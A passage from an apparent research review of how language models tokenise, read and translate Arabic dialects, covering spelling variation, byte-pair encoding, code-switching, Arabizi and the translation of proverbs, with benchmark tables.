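Verb prefixes and endings vary by city. *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization* (Alhafni, Al-Towaity and colleagues, 2024) lists "we say" as نقول in MSA and Doha, بنقول in Cairo, منقول in Beirut, كنقولو in Rabat and نقولو in Tunis. All of these contain the whole MSA word. Dialects also attach "to you" to the verb, while MSA writes it separately. *Curras + Baladi* (2022), which describes a Levantine corpus, gives the Lebanese example بقلكن, "I tell you". Some dialects also shorten prepositions, so "to the house", على البيت in MSA, becomes the single word عالبيت in Levantine.

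No authority can rule that a spelling of a dialect word is wrong. Habash, Eryani and colleagues, in *Unified Guidelines and Resources for Arabic Dialect Orthography*, found 27 spellings of *mabi'ulhash* on Google in September 2017. Writers chose whether to attach *ma*, whether to write the vowels in full, and whether to spell the verb with the *q* of MSA or with a hamza, the sign for the catch in the throat that Cairenes pronounce. The top two spellings had about 26,000 and 13,000 results, and most of the rest had 1,000 at most. Spellings with a hamza had 100 at most, so writers mostly kept the *q* that links the word to MSA.

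Writers also choose between sound and origin when spelling other words. People in the Gulf write *wayid*, "a lot", as وايد, which follows the sound, or as واجد, after a related MSA word (*ZAEBUC-Spoken*, 2024). In Beirut, "small" can be spelled زغيري or صغيرة, which is also the MSA spelling.

*Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic* (2012) proposed a standard spelling, known as CODA, for use by computers rather than the public. It began with Egyptian, and Habash and colleagues later produced a version, CODA*, for 28 cities from Rabat to Muscat. CODA generally spells a word's root letters as in the related MSA word but keeps the dialect's vocabulary and grammar. However, it writes negation and indirect-object pronouns as separate words, as *Normalized Orthography for Tunisian Arabic* (2024) explains. "Two coffees", which a Beirut translator in MADAR spelled تنان أهوة, becomes اثنين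 قهوة, so "coffee" is spelled as in MSA.

Habash and colleagues cite an estimate that close to 24% of words in Egyptian text depart from CODA, and another that 32% of words in online comments in MSA contain spelling errors. The figures are not directly comparable, because the Egyptian writers had never learned CODA, but the second shows that inconsistent spelling is also common in informal MSA. Unlike the dialects, however, MSA has a huge stock of edited news and books, where each word has one spelling.

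### How byte-pair encoding makes tokens

Most leading models use a method called byte-pair encoding, or BPE, according to *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic-centred model with a modified tokeniser. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress files, and Rico Sennrich and colleagues later adapted it for translation. The developers run it on a sample of text before pretraining:

1. Split every word into single characters.
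2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new piece wherever it occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

The tokeniser then applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text.

Here is an illustration with invented counts. The sample contains five written words, and the last two are spellings of the same Egyptian word.

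| Word | Meaning | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| كيف | how (MSA) | 40 |
| صيف | summer (MSA) | 15 |
| زاد | increased (MSA) | 12 |
| ازاي | how (Egyptian) | 3 |
| ازاى | how (Egyptian, final letter without dots) | 2 |

The letters ي and ف appear side by side 55 times across the words for "how" and "summer", so the program merges them first.

| Merge | Pair | Count | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ي + ف | 55 | يف |
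| 2 | ك + يف | 40 | كيف |
| 3 | ز + ا | 17 | زا |
| 4 | ص + يف | 15 | صيف |
| 5 | زا + د | 12 | زاد |

If the program stops here, each MSA word is one token and the Egyptian word is three: ا, زا and ي. The middle piece exists mainly because of the verb "increased". Three more merges would give each Egyptian spelling its own token, but nothing in the vocabulary would connect the two.

Real tokenisers usually start from bytes, with two bytes for each Arabic letter, and make tens of thousands of merges. Jais 2 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens designed for Arabic. Llama 2 had 32,000 tokens, mostly pieces of English (*Arabic Stable LM*, 2024).

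### How this could harm translation

When writers spell a word in several ways, a model may see few examples of each spelling. For example, if a word appears 35 times in one dialect's share of the text selected for Jais 2, and writers used four spellings equally often, the model would see each spelling about nine times.

Scattering could also affect which word a model writes. Suppose a model gives a dialect word a probability of 60% and its MSA synonym 40%. If the 60% is split among three spellings at 25%, 20% and 15%, the MSA word becomes the single most likely choice. This happens only if the spellings begin with different tokens, because otherwise their probabilities are combined when the model chooses the first token.

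A fragment such as زا occurs in many unrelated words, so it carries little meaning by itself, and the model has to learn a word's meaning from the sequence of fragments. Models do this routinely with rare words in every language, but they need enough examples.

A dialect word that stays whole can also cause trouble, because it may be spelled like an MSA word with another meaning. Keleg and colleagues give the examples of حد, which means "someone" in Egyptian and "limit" in MSA, and ماشي, which means "okay" in Egyptian and "walking" in MSA. In Moroccan, ماشي means "not", according to *Automatic Arabic Dialect Identification Systems for Written Texts* (2020), and برّاد is a kettle in Egypt and a fridge in the Levant. Such words are common enough to mislead researchers. Keleg and colleagues found 60 tweets containing a word from a published list of distinctively Egyptian words, but Egyptian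 readers judged that only 36 of them could be Egyptian. One tweet that readers accepted as Algerian and Tunisian used حد in its MSA sense, in a phrase for "until now".

A model can usually use context to tell the meanings apart, and splitting a word into several tokens can help. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested how well models recognised Arabic names and answered questions about them. The models did better on names that the tokeniser had split than on names that were a single token, and they did worst when that token was also an ordinary word.

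### Do tokenisers split dialect words more?

Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026), in *Morphemes Without Borders*, ran the tokenisers of seven models on MSA news and on Egyptian conversation. The table gives the average number of tokens per word.

| Tokeniser | MSA | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 1.77 |
| Cohere Command R7B | 1.92 | 1.84 |
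| Qwen 3 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 3.33 |

Every tokeniser used slightly fewer tokens per Egyptian word than per MSA word. But the Egyptian words came from conversation and the MSA words from news, where words are more complex. Both collections divide each word into its meaningful parts, averaging 1.80 parts per MSA word and 1.57 per Egyptian word. Per part, six of the seven tokenisers used 3% to 14% more tokens for Egyptian than for MSA, while GPT-4's used about 5% fewer. The differences are small whether counted per word or per part.

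Comparing sentences with the same meaning avoids the problem of genre. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's tokeniser needed an average of 11.5 tokens for a sentence in MSA, 11.3 for the same sentence in Moroccan Arabic written in Arabic letters, and 7.1 in English. The test had only ten sentences, but its result agrees with that of the larger test. Tokenisers clearly use more tokens for Arabic than for English, but almost the same number for the two kinds of Arabic. Even the larger gap between Arabic and English does not reliably predict quality. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found about 2.4 tokens per Arabic word against 1.5 to 1.6 for English, yet some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, performed fairly consistently across the two languages.

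Alakeel and colleagues also asked the seven models to form Arabic words by fitting a three-letter root into a pattern of vowels and extra letters, as the root *k-t-b*, "write", and the pattern *maf'ul* give *maktub*. Some of the roots were invented, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. On the invented words, GPT-4, whose tokeniser splits Arabic most, got 92% right, and GPT-4o got 97%. ALLaM, whose tokeniser splits it least, got 20%. Fanar got 52%. Its tokeniser was designed to keep the meaningful parts of words whole, but on the MSA news its splits matched only about a fifth of the boundaries between those parts. The models also differ in size and training, and Alakeel and colleagues stress that such correlations do not establish causes. But GPT-4's score shows that a model can handle Arabic word formation very well even when its tokeniser breaks words into tiny pieces.

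### Tests that change the spelling or the splitting

Srivastava and Chiang came closer to testing causes in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (August 2026). They continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on altered versions of German, Italian and Arabic web text, mostly in the standard varieties. One version changed letters at random. Another kept every letter but made the tokeniser skip some of its merges at random, which split the same words in different ways. A third changed letters according to patterns of sound change. A control version left the text unchanged.

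Like Khalak and colleagues, they then trained probes on the frozen models. They trained the probes only on standard-language examples and tested them on dialects. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the dialects. The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for finding names, which was scored by F1 and tested only on Egyptian.

| Task | No extra training | Unchanged text | Random letter changes | Varied splitting |
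|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, topic | 73.9 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 76.1 |
| Arabic, sentiment | 54.5 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Arabic, finding names | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.7 | 52.9 |
| German, type of request | 61.1 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 63.3 |

For Arabic, training on altered text helped about as much as extra training on ordinary text, and the differences between versions were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Random letter changes helped much more in German, whose dialects in this test differ from the standard largely in spelling. If unfamiliar spellings or token splits were the main obstacle for Arabic, training on altered ones should have brought a similar gain.

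However, Llama 2 is a poor model for studying how Arabic words are split. It used 5.43 tokens per word for MSA and 5.46 for the dialects, or nearly one token per letter, so dialect spellings could hardly have split words further. Srivastava and Chiang repeated part of the experiment once with Qwen2-7B, which had seen more multilingual text. Extra training on text with letter changes raised Arabic dialect sentiment accuracy from 62.2% to 67.9%, while extra training on unchanged text lowered it to 61.2%. On topics and names, training with letter changes made almost no difference compared with no extra training. One run is not enough to decide whether the gain in sentiment accuracy is real.

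The same study also measured how well Llama 2 predicted each variety, in bits per character:

bits per character = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ number of characters

Before the extra training, the model scored 2.3 bits per letter on MSA and 2.7 on the Arabic dialects. Lower is better, and each extra bit halves the probability the model gives the text. Over a five-letter word, the difference adds up to two bits, so the dialect text gets about a quarter of the probability. The splitting of words into tokens can hardly explain this, because the number of tokens per word was almost the same. Extra training on unchanged text improved the scores to 1.7 and 2.2 but did not narrow the gap. The gap was far wider in German (2.1 against 3.6) and Italian (2.1 against 3.3). The Arabic figures probably understate the problem, because three of the seven FLORES Arabic dialects in this test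 reportedly overlap heavily with MSA.

These tasks all involve classifying text or finding names in it, not translating. *DialUp!* (Bafna, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested translation from dialects into English. It trained existing models on artificial dialects, made by changing sounds, word endings and small grammatical words in 100,000 MSA sentences with English translations. M2M-100, a dedicated translation system, averaged 20.2 BLEU on seven Arabic varieties that it translated poorly. Training on the artificial dialects added 1.0 point, compared with 0.3 for ordinary MSA sentences and 0.2 for random changes. The same method added 11.5 points for Romance languages. The artificial dialects almost never replaced a content word, but Arabic dialects differ most in vocabulary. The small gain therefore suggests that unfamiliar words are a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar forms of known words.

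Bafna and colleagues also tried the reverse, replacing dialect words with MSA ones before translating. With M2M-100, replacing only grammatical words such as pronouns and prepositions raised the score by 0.8 points, while replacing content words lowered it by 2.2. With Aya-23, a general-purpose model, every kind of replacement lowered the score on the one Arabic dialect in the comparison, by 1.8 to 6.9 points. The dictionaries that supplied the replacements had many gaps, and the researchers did not use context to choose among meanings, so these results are weak evidence against converting dialect to MSA. They also don't isolate the effect of spelling.

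*Challenging Language-Dependent Segmentation for Arabic* (2017) compared ways of splitting the same Arabic text for machine translation. BPE worked about as well as splitting words into their meaningful parts for translation into English, and slightly worse for translation into Arabic. If linguistically correct splits help so little, poor splits are unlikely to explain much of the gap between dialects and standard Arabic.

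Some evidence suggests that consistent spelling helps. Habash and colleagues report that a variant of CODA reduced both the number of unknown words and the perplexity in speech recognition. Alhafni and colleagues trained models to convert dialect text to CODA automatically, using 10,000 MADAR sentences in both spellings, and found that telling the model which dialect it was reading improved the conversion. The most frequent correction in Cairo sentences was removing a space, for instance after "and". Alhafni and colleagues recommend converting dialect text this way before translating it, but they did not measure the effect on translation.

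These results suggest that spelling and the splitting of words into tokens are minor causes of models' difficulty in reading the dialects. There is much less evidence about writing them, where the gap is largest. Neither Srivastava and Chiang nor Bafna and colleagues had models write dialect, so their results do not rule out that competing spellings push a model towards the MSA word. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same dialect text, one in its original spelling and the other in CODA, and count how often each uses an MSA word when asked for dialect.

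## Sentences that mix languages or use Latin letters

Most tests of spelling use text in a single variety of Arabic, written in Arabic letters, but much of what Arabs write to each other mixes languages or varieties, or uses Latin letters. A student in Cairo may put English nouns into an Egyptian sentence, and an Algerian may use a French adjective. Linguists call this switching between languages or varieties code-switching. Many people also write their dialect in Latin letters and digits, which is called Arabizi or Franco-Arabic. Code-switching may itself make translation harder, or it may just be common in the kind of informal writing that models have rarely seen. The evidence suggests that Latin letters cause serious trouble for models that have seen little Arabic written this way, while English words in an Arabic sentence often make it easier for models to understand.

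### What the mixtures look like

| Mixture | Sentence | Pronunciation (approximate) | Word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian and English | كان في actually جزء related to research | *kan fi* actually *guz'* related to research | was there actually part related to research |
| Algerian and French | راني fatigué بزاف | *rani* fatigué *bezzaf* | I-am tired very |
| Egyptian and MSA | لازم نناقش هذه القضية عشان الناس مش فاهمة | *lazim nina'ish hadhihi l-qadiyya ashan in-nas mish fahma* | must we-discuss this the-issue because the-people not understanding |
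| Tunisian in Latin letters | fesh takra? | *fesh takra* | in-what you-study |

The Algerian sentence and the one with MSA are made-up examples of common patterns. In the one with MSA, *hadhihi l-qadiyya* ("this issue") is the MSA phrase, and an Egyptian would otherwise say *il-qadiyya di*. The Tunisian question is from a social media comment that Mahdi collected for *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025).

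The Egyptian–English sentence is from 12 hours of transcribed interviews, which translators for *ArzEn-ST* (Hamed, Habash and colleagues, 2022) put into both all-English and all-Egyptian versions. The 38 speakers were students and employees of the German University in Cairo, which teaches in English, and the interviewers neither encouraged nor discouraged mixing. Of the 6,216 sentences, 63.7% mix the two languages, 33.2% are only Arabic and 3.1% are only English. Egyptians who did not study in English probably mix much less.

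People also mix languages less when they type than when they speak. Hamed and colleagues point out that switching scripts mid-sentence discourages writers, so they either stay in one language or write both in one script. Mixing is easy in Arabizi because the Arabic is already in Latin letters. Writers use digits for some sounds that English lacks (3 for ع and 7 for ح), as in *7aga gameda*, Egyptian slang for "something great".

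### What a model has to do with a mixed sentence

A model first has to identify the language of each word. The change of alphabet makes this easy in the Egyptian–English example, but Arabizi writes Arabic, French and English words in the same letters, and the spelling varies. Mahdi's comments contain *fesh*, which spells the *sh* sound as in English, and *chay* ("thing"), which spells it as in French. The *k* in *takra* stands for ق, which other writers spell *q* or 9. When a sentence mixes MSA and a dialect, the alphabet does not change, and some words mean different things in the two varieties.

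In some mixed sentences, the model must interpret foreign words with Arabic prefixes or suffixes attached. In ArzEn, 46% of the mixed sentences have at least one such word. The transcripts mark where the Arabic and foreign parts join with a sign, shown here as a plus.

| Written form | Parts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| لل+project | to-the + project | for the project |
| لل+task+ات | to-the + task + plural ending | to the tasks |
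| بي+ask | he, habitually + ask | he asks |

Speakers in the Maghreb do the same with French verbs. In *ntéléphonilek*, "I'll phone you", *n-* means "I" and *-lek* means "to you". The foreign part of such a word names the action, and the Arabic part shows who is acting and when. A model that recognises only the English in بي+ask can identify the action but not who is doing it. The published ArzEn scores cover whole sentences, so they don't show how often models miss the Arabic part.

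If the output should be plain Egyptian, replacing an English word can also require changing the words around it. One speaker said *environment mukhtalif*, "a different environment", with a masculine adjective. The Egyptian word for environment, *bi'a*, is feminine, so the translator had to write *bi'a mukhtalifa*. A model that replaced only the noun would leave the adjective in the wrong gender.

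The model also has to choose which foreign words to keep, translate or respell. Hamed and colleagues gave their translators rules for this. The translators could keep words that Egyptians have fully adopted, such as "mobile" and "laptop", but in Arabic letters. They were to translate "presentation" as عرض تقديمي and spell abbreviations such as NLP the way people pronounce them. When speakers said the same thing twice, once in each language, as in *quote aw ma'ula* ("a quote or a quote"), the translators could repeat the Arabic word.

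*ArzEn-LLM* (Heakl, Zaghloul and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a mixed phrase for "I check the email" is translated as ببص على رسايلي, "I look at my messages". Keeping the word *email* would be just as reasonable, since many Egyptians would say it, but a model that did so would lose points against this reference translation.

Models sometimes add too much English and sometimes remove the mixture or the dialect. *Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Egyptian models that, after instruction training, put too much English into their answers even when the user had written only in Arabic. The developers had Anthropic's Claude rewrite such answers with more natural mixing, and trained the models to prefer the rewritten versions. Mahdi reports that GPT-4o mini and Grok 3 tended to turn Tunisian words into MSA or English when the task was only to change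 the alphabet. Jon and colleagues' annotators counted unnatural code-switching as a dialect error, which allowed mixing that an Egyptian would find normal.

### Translating Egyptian mixed with English

Hamed and colleagues trained small translation systems on ArzEn, first on its 3,344 training sentences alone and then with 324,000 more Egyptian–English pairs. Two years later, Heakl and colleagues fine-tuned general-purpose models on the same 3,344 sentences. The table gives BLEU scores for translating the mixed sentences.

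| System | Into English | Into plain Egyptian |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 system, ArzEn only | 8.6 | 48.0 |
| 2022 system, with 324,000 more pairs | 34.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.2 | |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 34.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 38.0 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 87.2 |

The scores into Egyptian are high partly because about 85% of the words are already Arabic and hardly need to change. If the other 15% were scattered at random, a run of n words would need no changes with probability 0.85ⁿ, and a program that returned its input unchanged would score about 0.85^2.5, or 67 BLEU. By that estimate, the first 2022 system scored lower than copying the input would, and Llama 3's 87.2 is about 20 points higher.

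The scores for translation into English are more informative. Gemma 1.1 2B, a very small model, matched a system trained on a hundred times as many sentence pairs, so it had evidently learned much of what it needed in pretraining. Llama 3's score fell slightly, to 52.3, when it was given more parallel text.

The two studies may not be exactly comparable. Heakl and colleagues report a test set of 1,402 sentences, which is the size of ArzEn's development set, while Hamed and colleagues used a test set of 1,470. Heakl and colleagues also asked 65 university students to rate English translations. The average rating was 9.2 out of 10, but the students saw only ten sentences.

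Researchers have studied mixtures of Egyptian and MSA less. *Investigating Code-Mixed Modern Standard Arabic-Egyptian to English Machine Translation* (Nagoudi, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2021) describes the winning entry in a contest on translating such text, which had a BLEU score of 25.72. The team got reasonable results from systems trained only on MSA–English pairs, although training on dialect data helped. This fits other evidence that a model trained only on MSA can handle a good deal of dialect text.

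### Dialect in Latin letters

Few experiments test translation from Arabizi. In one, Mahdi, working alone, rewrote 100 Tunisian comments in Arabic letters and translated them into English. Seven models did both tasks in November 2025. For the rewriting in Arabic letters, the table gives the character error rate. This is the number of single-letter corrections needed divided by the length of the correct version, so lower is better. For the translations, the table gives BLEU and METEOR scores, both multiplied by 100. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different word endings.

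| Model | Character error rate | BLEU into English | METEOR into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 11 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 | 12 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 9 | 35 |
| Grok 3 | 0.23 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 10 | 37 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 1.29 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen 3 | 3.16 | 2 | 9 |

The best model's output needed about three corrections per comment. An error rate above 1 means the output needed more corrections than the correct version has letters, so Mixtral and Qwen 3 must often have written something much longer than a respelling. Grok 3 changed the alphabet almost as well as the leading models but failed at translation. Mahdi attributes the failure to a lack of North African training data, but that should have made changing the alphabet difficult for Grok too. Grok may instead have answered in the wrong form.

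The BLEU scores are low even for the best models. The comments are about 19 letters long, and a translation of three or four words rarely matches a reference exactly, so METEOR is the better measure. The sample is small, and Mahdi calls the results exploratory. The dataset has every comment in both alphabets, but the paper reports only one set of translation scores, so it doesn't show how much the Latin letters added to the difficulty.

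Shang and colleagues compared the two alphabets, but on comprehension rather than translation. They had Claude translate English multiple-choice tests into Egyptian Arabic and also converted four of the translated tests to Latin letters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Arabic letters, then in Latin letters. RACE appears twice because it has questions for two school levels.

| Test | Random guessing | ALLaM-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Nile-Chat-4B |
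|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 25 | 57.3 → 32.2 | 42.6 → 30.9 | 55.9 → 50.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 66.1 → 53.1 | 60.3 → 52.8 | 67.3 → 65.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a gap refers to) | 50 | 62.2 → 50.6 | 56.5 → 48.6 | 61.9 → 60.6 |
| RACE, high school reading | 25 | 39.5 → 25.1 | 33.7 → 25.5 | 42.1 → 37.4 |
| RACE, middle school reading | 25 | 45.2 → 31.9 | 40.1 → 26.9 | 46.0 → 43.1 |

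ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-centred model, lost 15 points on average and scored little better than chance in Latin letters. All thirteen general and Arabic-centred models tested had similar trouble, and even the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached only 37.5% on HellaSwag. Nile-Chat-4B lost 3 points on average. Its developers had trained the base version of Gemma-3-4B on a large collection of Egyptian text, including 255 million words in Latin letters.

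This is good evidence that Arabizi is hard because it is rare in training data, and that training on it removes most of the difficulty. But the team made the Latin-letter training text by having Claude respell Arabic text. If Claude also wrote the Latin versions of the tests, Nile-Chat was tested on the same spelling patterns it was trained on, and real Egyptians spell less predictably. The same doubt applies to the test of converting text between alphabets, where Nile-Chat-12B scored 52.2 BLEU and Gemma-3-12B scored 2.8.

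Shang had earlier led the work on Atlas-Chat, a model for Moroccan Arabic, but the team describes Nile-Chat as the first Arabic model built for both the Arabic and Latin alphabets. The training data for *Jais 2*, a later model, also includes Arabizi.

### The same sentence with and without mixing

Code-switched text often has other features that make it hard to translate. More than a quarter of the ArzEn sentences contain a false start or a repetition, and the translators had to reproduce them, as in "apart from the the bachelor project". A low score on such sentences may have nothing to do with the English words, so the fairest test compares sentences that differ only in how they mix languages.

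*Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with three tests that exist in several languages, covering reading comprehension, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another. Claude replaced nouns in one language's version of a question with the matching nouns from another language's version. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Arabic only | Arabic with English nouns | English with Arabic nouns | English only |
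|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | 45 | 47 | 54 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40 | 48 | 49 | 56 |
| ALLaM-7B | 51 | 52 | 55 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 48 | 47 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47 | 52 | 52 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 44 | 48 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 66 | 66 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63 | 66 | 65 | 69 |

English nouns raised every model's score on the Arabic questions, by 13 points for Mistral, the weakest in Arabic, and by one point for ALLaM, the strongest of the small models in Arabic. Arabic nouns lowered every model's score on the English questions. In all eight cases, scores on both mixed versions fell between those on plain Arabic and plain English, as we would expect if the models simply did better the more English they saw.

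The results for French and German suggest that mixing languages also lowers scores slightly by itself. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 69% in English and 68% in French, but 65% on English questions with French nouns. Llama 3.1 70B scored 70% in English, 67% in German and 66% on English questions with German nouns. The mixed scores were only one to three points below the French and German scores, and errors that Claude may have introduced when it replaced the nouns could account for a difference that small.

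Which words were switched seemed to matter little. Mohamed and colleagues expected that replacing about a fifth of the words at random, regardless of grammar, would do more damage than replacing nouns. For Arabic words in English text, it did slightly less damage, although the two methods may have replaced different amounts of text. Telling the models that the text was mixed had no consistent effect. On English text with Arabic nouns, it raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score from 65% to 70% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 66% to 53%.

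These experiments are only indirect evidence about dialect translation, because they measure comprehension and the Arabic is apparently MSA. The questions were also written in English first, so an English noun often restores the original term and may undo a poor translation. Real speakers do something similar when they use the English name for something they learned about in English, but not when they add "actually" or "okay".

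For translation into English, embedded English words should help even more, because the model can copy them. Nearly a fifth of the words in ArzEn's mixed sentences are English or have an English stem. French words probably help with Maghrebi dialects too, since most models know French far better than Algerian, but Mohamed and colleagues did not test French words in Arabic text.

The published scores for ArzEn cover only translation from its mixed sentences. Each of these sentences also has a plain Egyptian version and an English reference, so researchers could test the effect of mixing directly by translating both versions into English and comparing the scores. This comparison would slightly favour the mixed version, because the English references keep many of the speaker's own English words.

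### What the standard tests leave out

MADAR and FLORES+ probably contain little natural mixing. MADAR's tourist phrases, such as requests for directions, give translators little reason to use foreign words. FLORES+ consists of sentences from news, encyclopedia and travel pages, which translators tend to put into formal language. Hamed and colleagues argue that even translators who try to write mixed text follow the grammar of the source sentence and mostly replace single nouns, because that is the easiest kind of switch. They also warn against testing on artificially mixed text, which would include the questions Mohamed and colleagues used.

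Other dialect collections have similar limits. *Can LLMs Translate Cultural Nuance in Dialects?*, by Yakhni and Chehab, criticises the existing Lebanese–English datasets because their Lebanese is not native and lacks cultural context, and introduces a new dataset built from a podcast. The developers of Jais 2 note that Arabic benchmarks rarely cover different scripts.

The omission could distort scores in either direction. When models translate into English, tests without foreign words may make dialect look slightly harder than it is in bilingual speakers' messages. When they translate into a dialect, a model that uses French the way an Algerian would can lose points because the reference translation has fewer French words. The lack of Arabizi matters most because it hides a failure that affects many of the smaller models, including ALLaM-7B, which was the best small model in Al Kautsar and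 colleagues' translation test.

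## Idioms, proverbs and other figurative meaning

A model can identify the literal meaning of every word in a dialect sentence and still mistranslate it. Moroccans describe an evasive person by saying "there is dough in his belly" (فكرشو العجينة), and the literal words don't reveal that meaning. Such expressions are common in conversation. The dialects also have regional idioms that MSA often lacks, as Al Kautsar and colleagues note, so knowing MSA may not help.

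A model learns what an ordinary word means from the many sentences that contain it. Proverbs are harder to learn this way because people who use one in conversation assume the listener knows it and rarely explain it. The explanations are mostly in reference works. *A Benchmark Corpus of Yemeni Proverbs for Figurative and Cultural Language Modeling* (Thmer, Al-Laith and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,252 Yemeni proverbs with explanations in MSA, taken from four printed anthologies and three websites. Because written dialect is scarce, a model may also see a given proverb only a few times.

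A model can mistranslate an idiom in three ways. It may take the words literally, it may not know what the idiom means, or it may know the meaning but choose an English expression that doesn't fit. Literal translation is the most common error in the strongest models, although the tests can't always show what caused it.

### Four translations of one proverb

The proverb *ja ykahhalha 'maha* (جا يكحلها عماها) literally means "he came to put kohl (a cosmetic) on her eyes and blinded her." Egyptians and Levantines use versions of it too. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) included it in a test of 19 models, with its figurative meaning as the reference translation: "He tried to fix the situation but ended up making it worse."

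The table compares four possible translations. GPT-4.1 produced the paraphrase in that test, and Atlas-Chat 27B, a model adapted to Moroccan Arabic, produced "Add insult to injury". The other two are made-up examples. The last two columns give estimated ratings for each translation on the five-point scales in *Jawaher* (Magdy, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy means conveying the proverb's meaning and intent, and idiomaticity means sounding like something a native English speaker would say.

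| Translation | Type | Words also in the reference | Accuracy | Idiomaticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He came to put kohl on her eyes and blinded her | literal | 2 of 11 | 2 | 2 |
| He tried to fix it, but made it worse | paraphrase | 7 of 9 | 5 | 4 |
| The cure was worse than the disease | English equivalent | 2 of 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Add insult to injury | wrong idiom | 1 of 4 | 2 | 5 |

"Add insult to injury" means hurting someone who has already suffered, so it loses the idea of an attempt to help. Yet the proportion of its words that match the reference is almost as high as for the good English equivalent. Only the paraphrase would get a good BLEU score, because the reference happens to be a paraphrase. The wrong idiom would get full marks for idiomaticity, so the idiomaticity score means little without the accuracy score.

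### Proverbs from twenty varieties

Jawaher contains 10,037 proverbs, 604 in MSA and the rest in the dialects of 19 countries. Professional translators put 4,334 of them into English. They found an English equivalent for 1,289 (30%), paraphrased 840 (19%) and translated the other 2,205 (51%) literally. Many Arabic proverbs have no English counterpart, so a model's literal translation is not always a failure.

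Some of the equivalents are also doubtful. The Iraqi proverb "learns cupping on the heads of orphans" (cupping is a traditional medical treatment) refers to people who experiment at the expense of the weak. Jawaher pairs it with "A burnt child dreads the fire", which is about avoiding what has hurt you before. A model that translated the proverb correctly would get a low score against that reference.

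Magdy and colleagues gave seven models ten proverbs from each variety and asked for an English equivalent or meaning, plus explanations in Arabic and English. Two raters with degrees in linguistics and translation scored the answers. GPT-4o's translations did best, with 3.04 for accuracy and 4.81 for idiomaticity. Gemma 2 9B's translations scored 2.06 and 4.44, so they sounded almost as natural but were much less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 1.55 for accuracy.

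GPT-4o apparently often explained roughly what a proverb meant but gave an English translation that didn't convey it. In Magdy and colleagues' evaluation, its English explanations scored 4.25 for correctness, over a point more than its translations scored for accuracy, though accuracy also covers nuance and cultural context. Magdy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models can translate proverbs idiomatically but struggle to explain them, and the explanations did lack detail and cultural background.

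The automatic scores showed little of this. BERTScore, which compares words using a neural network's representations of their meaning, gave GPT-4o's translations 91.2 and Llama 3.1's 89.4, although the human raters found GPT-4o about twice as accurate. GPT-4o also failed as a judge. The two human raters agreed almost perfectly on idiomaticity (0.96), but agreement fell to 0.20 when GPT-4o's ratings were added. The researchers therefore reported only the human scores.

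### Taking the words literally

R'baiti and colleagues collected 423 Moroccan idioms, metaphors and proverbs to test on their own, and a further 1,801 sentences containing figurative language. Each item has a literal English translation and one that gives the intended meaning. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the models' translations from 1 to 5 for adequacy, or how well they preserve the meaning. Three native speakers rated a sample of 380, and their average ratings correlated closely with Gemini's (0.82).

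The table gives the adequacy scores with no worked examples in the prompt and with six.

| Model | Expression alone | Alone, six examples | In a sentence | In a sentence, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.13 | 3.75 | 3.82 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.96 | 3.84 | 3.68 | 4.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.67 | 3.39 | 3.18 | 3.89 |
| Atlas-Chat 27B | 2.37 | 2.40 | 2.87 | 1.77 |
| ALLaM-7B | 1.85 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 3.08 |
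| NLLB 3.3B | 1.45 | | 1.62 | |

NLLB, the dedicated translation system, did worse than the other models in the table, as we would expect if few idioms occur in the sentence pairs it learned from. Without worked examples, every model in the table scores higher on expressions in sentences than on expressions alone. With six examples, every model except Atlas-Chat 27B still does. Its score falls from 2.40 for expressions alone to 1.77 for expressions in sentences. But the comparison probably overstates how much context helps. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of the sentences after being told what each expression meant, so a sentence may give the meaning away. For example, the sentence for "dough in his belly" goes on to say that the man's intentions are unclear. A model can also earn points for translating the ordinary words around the idiom.

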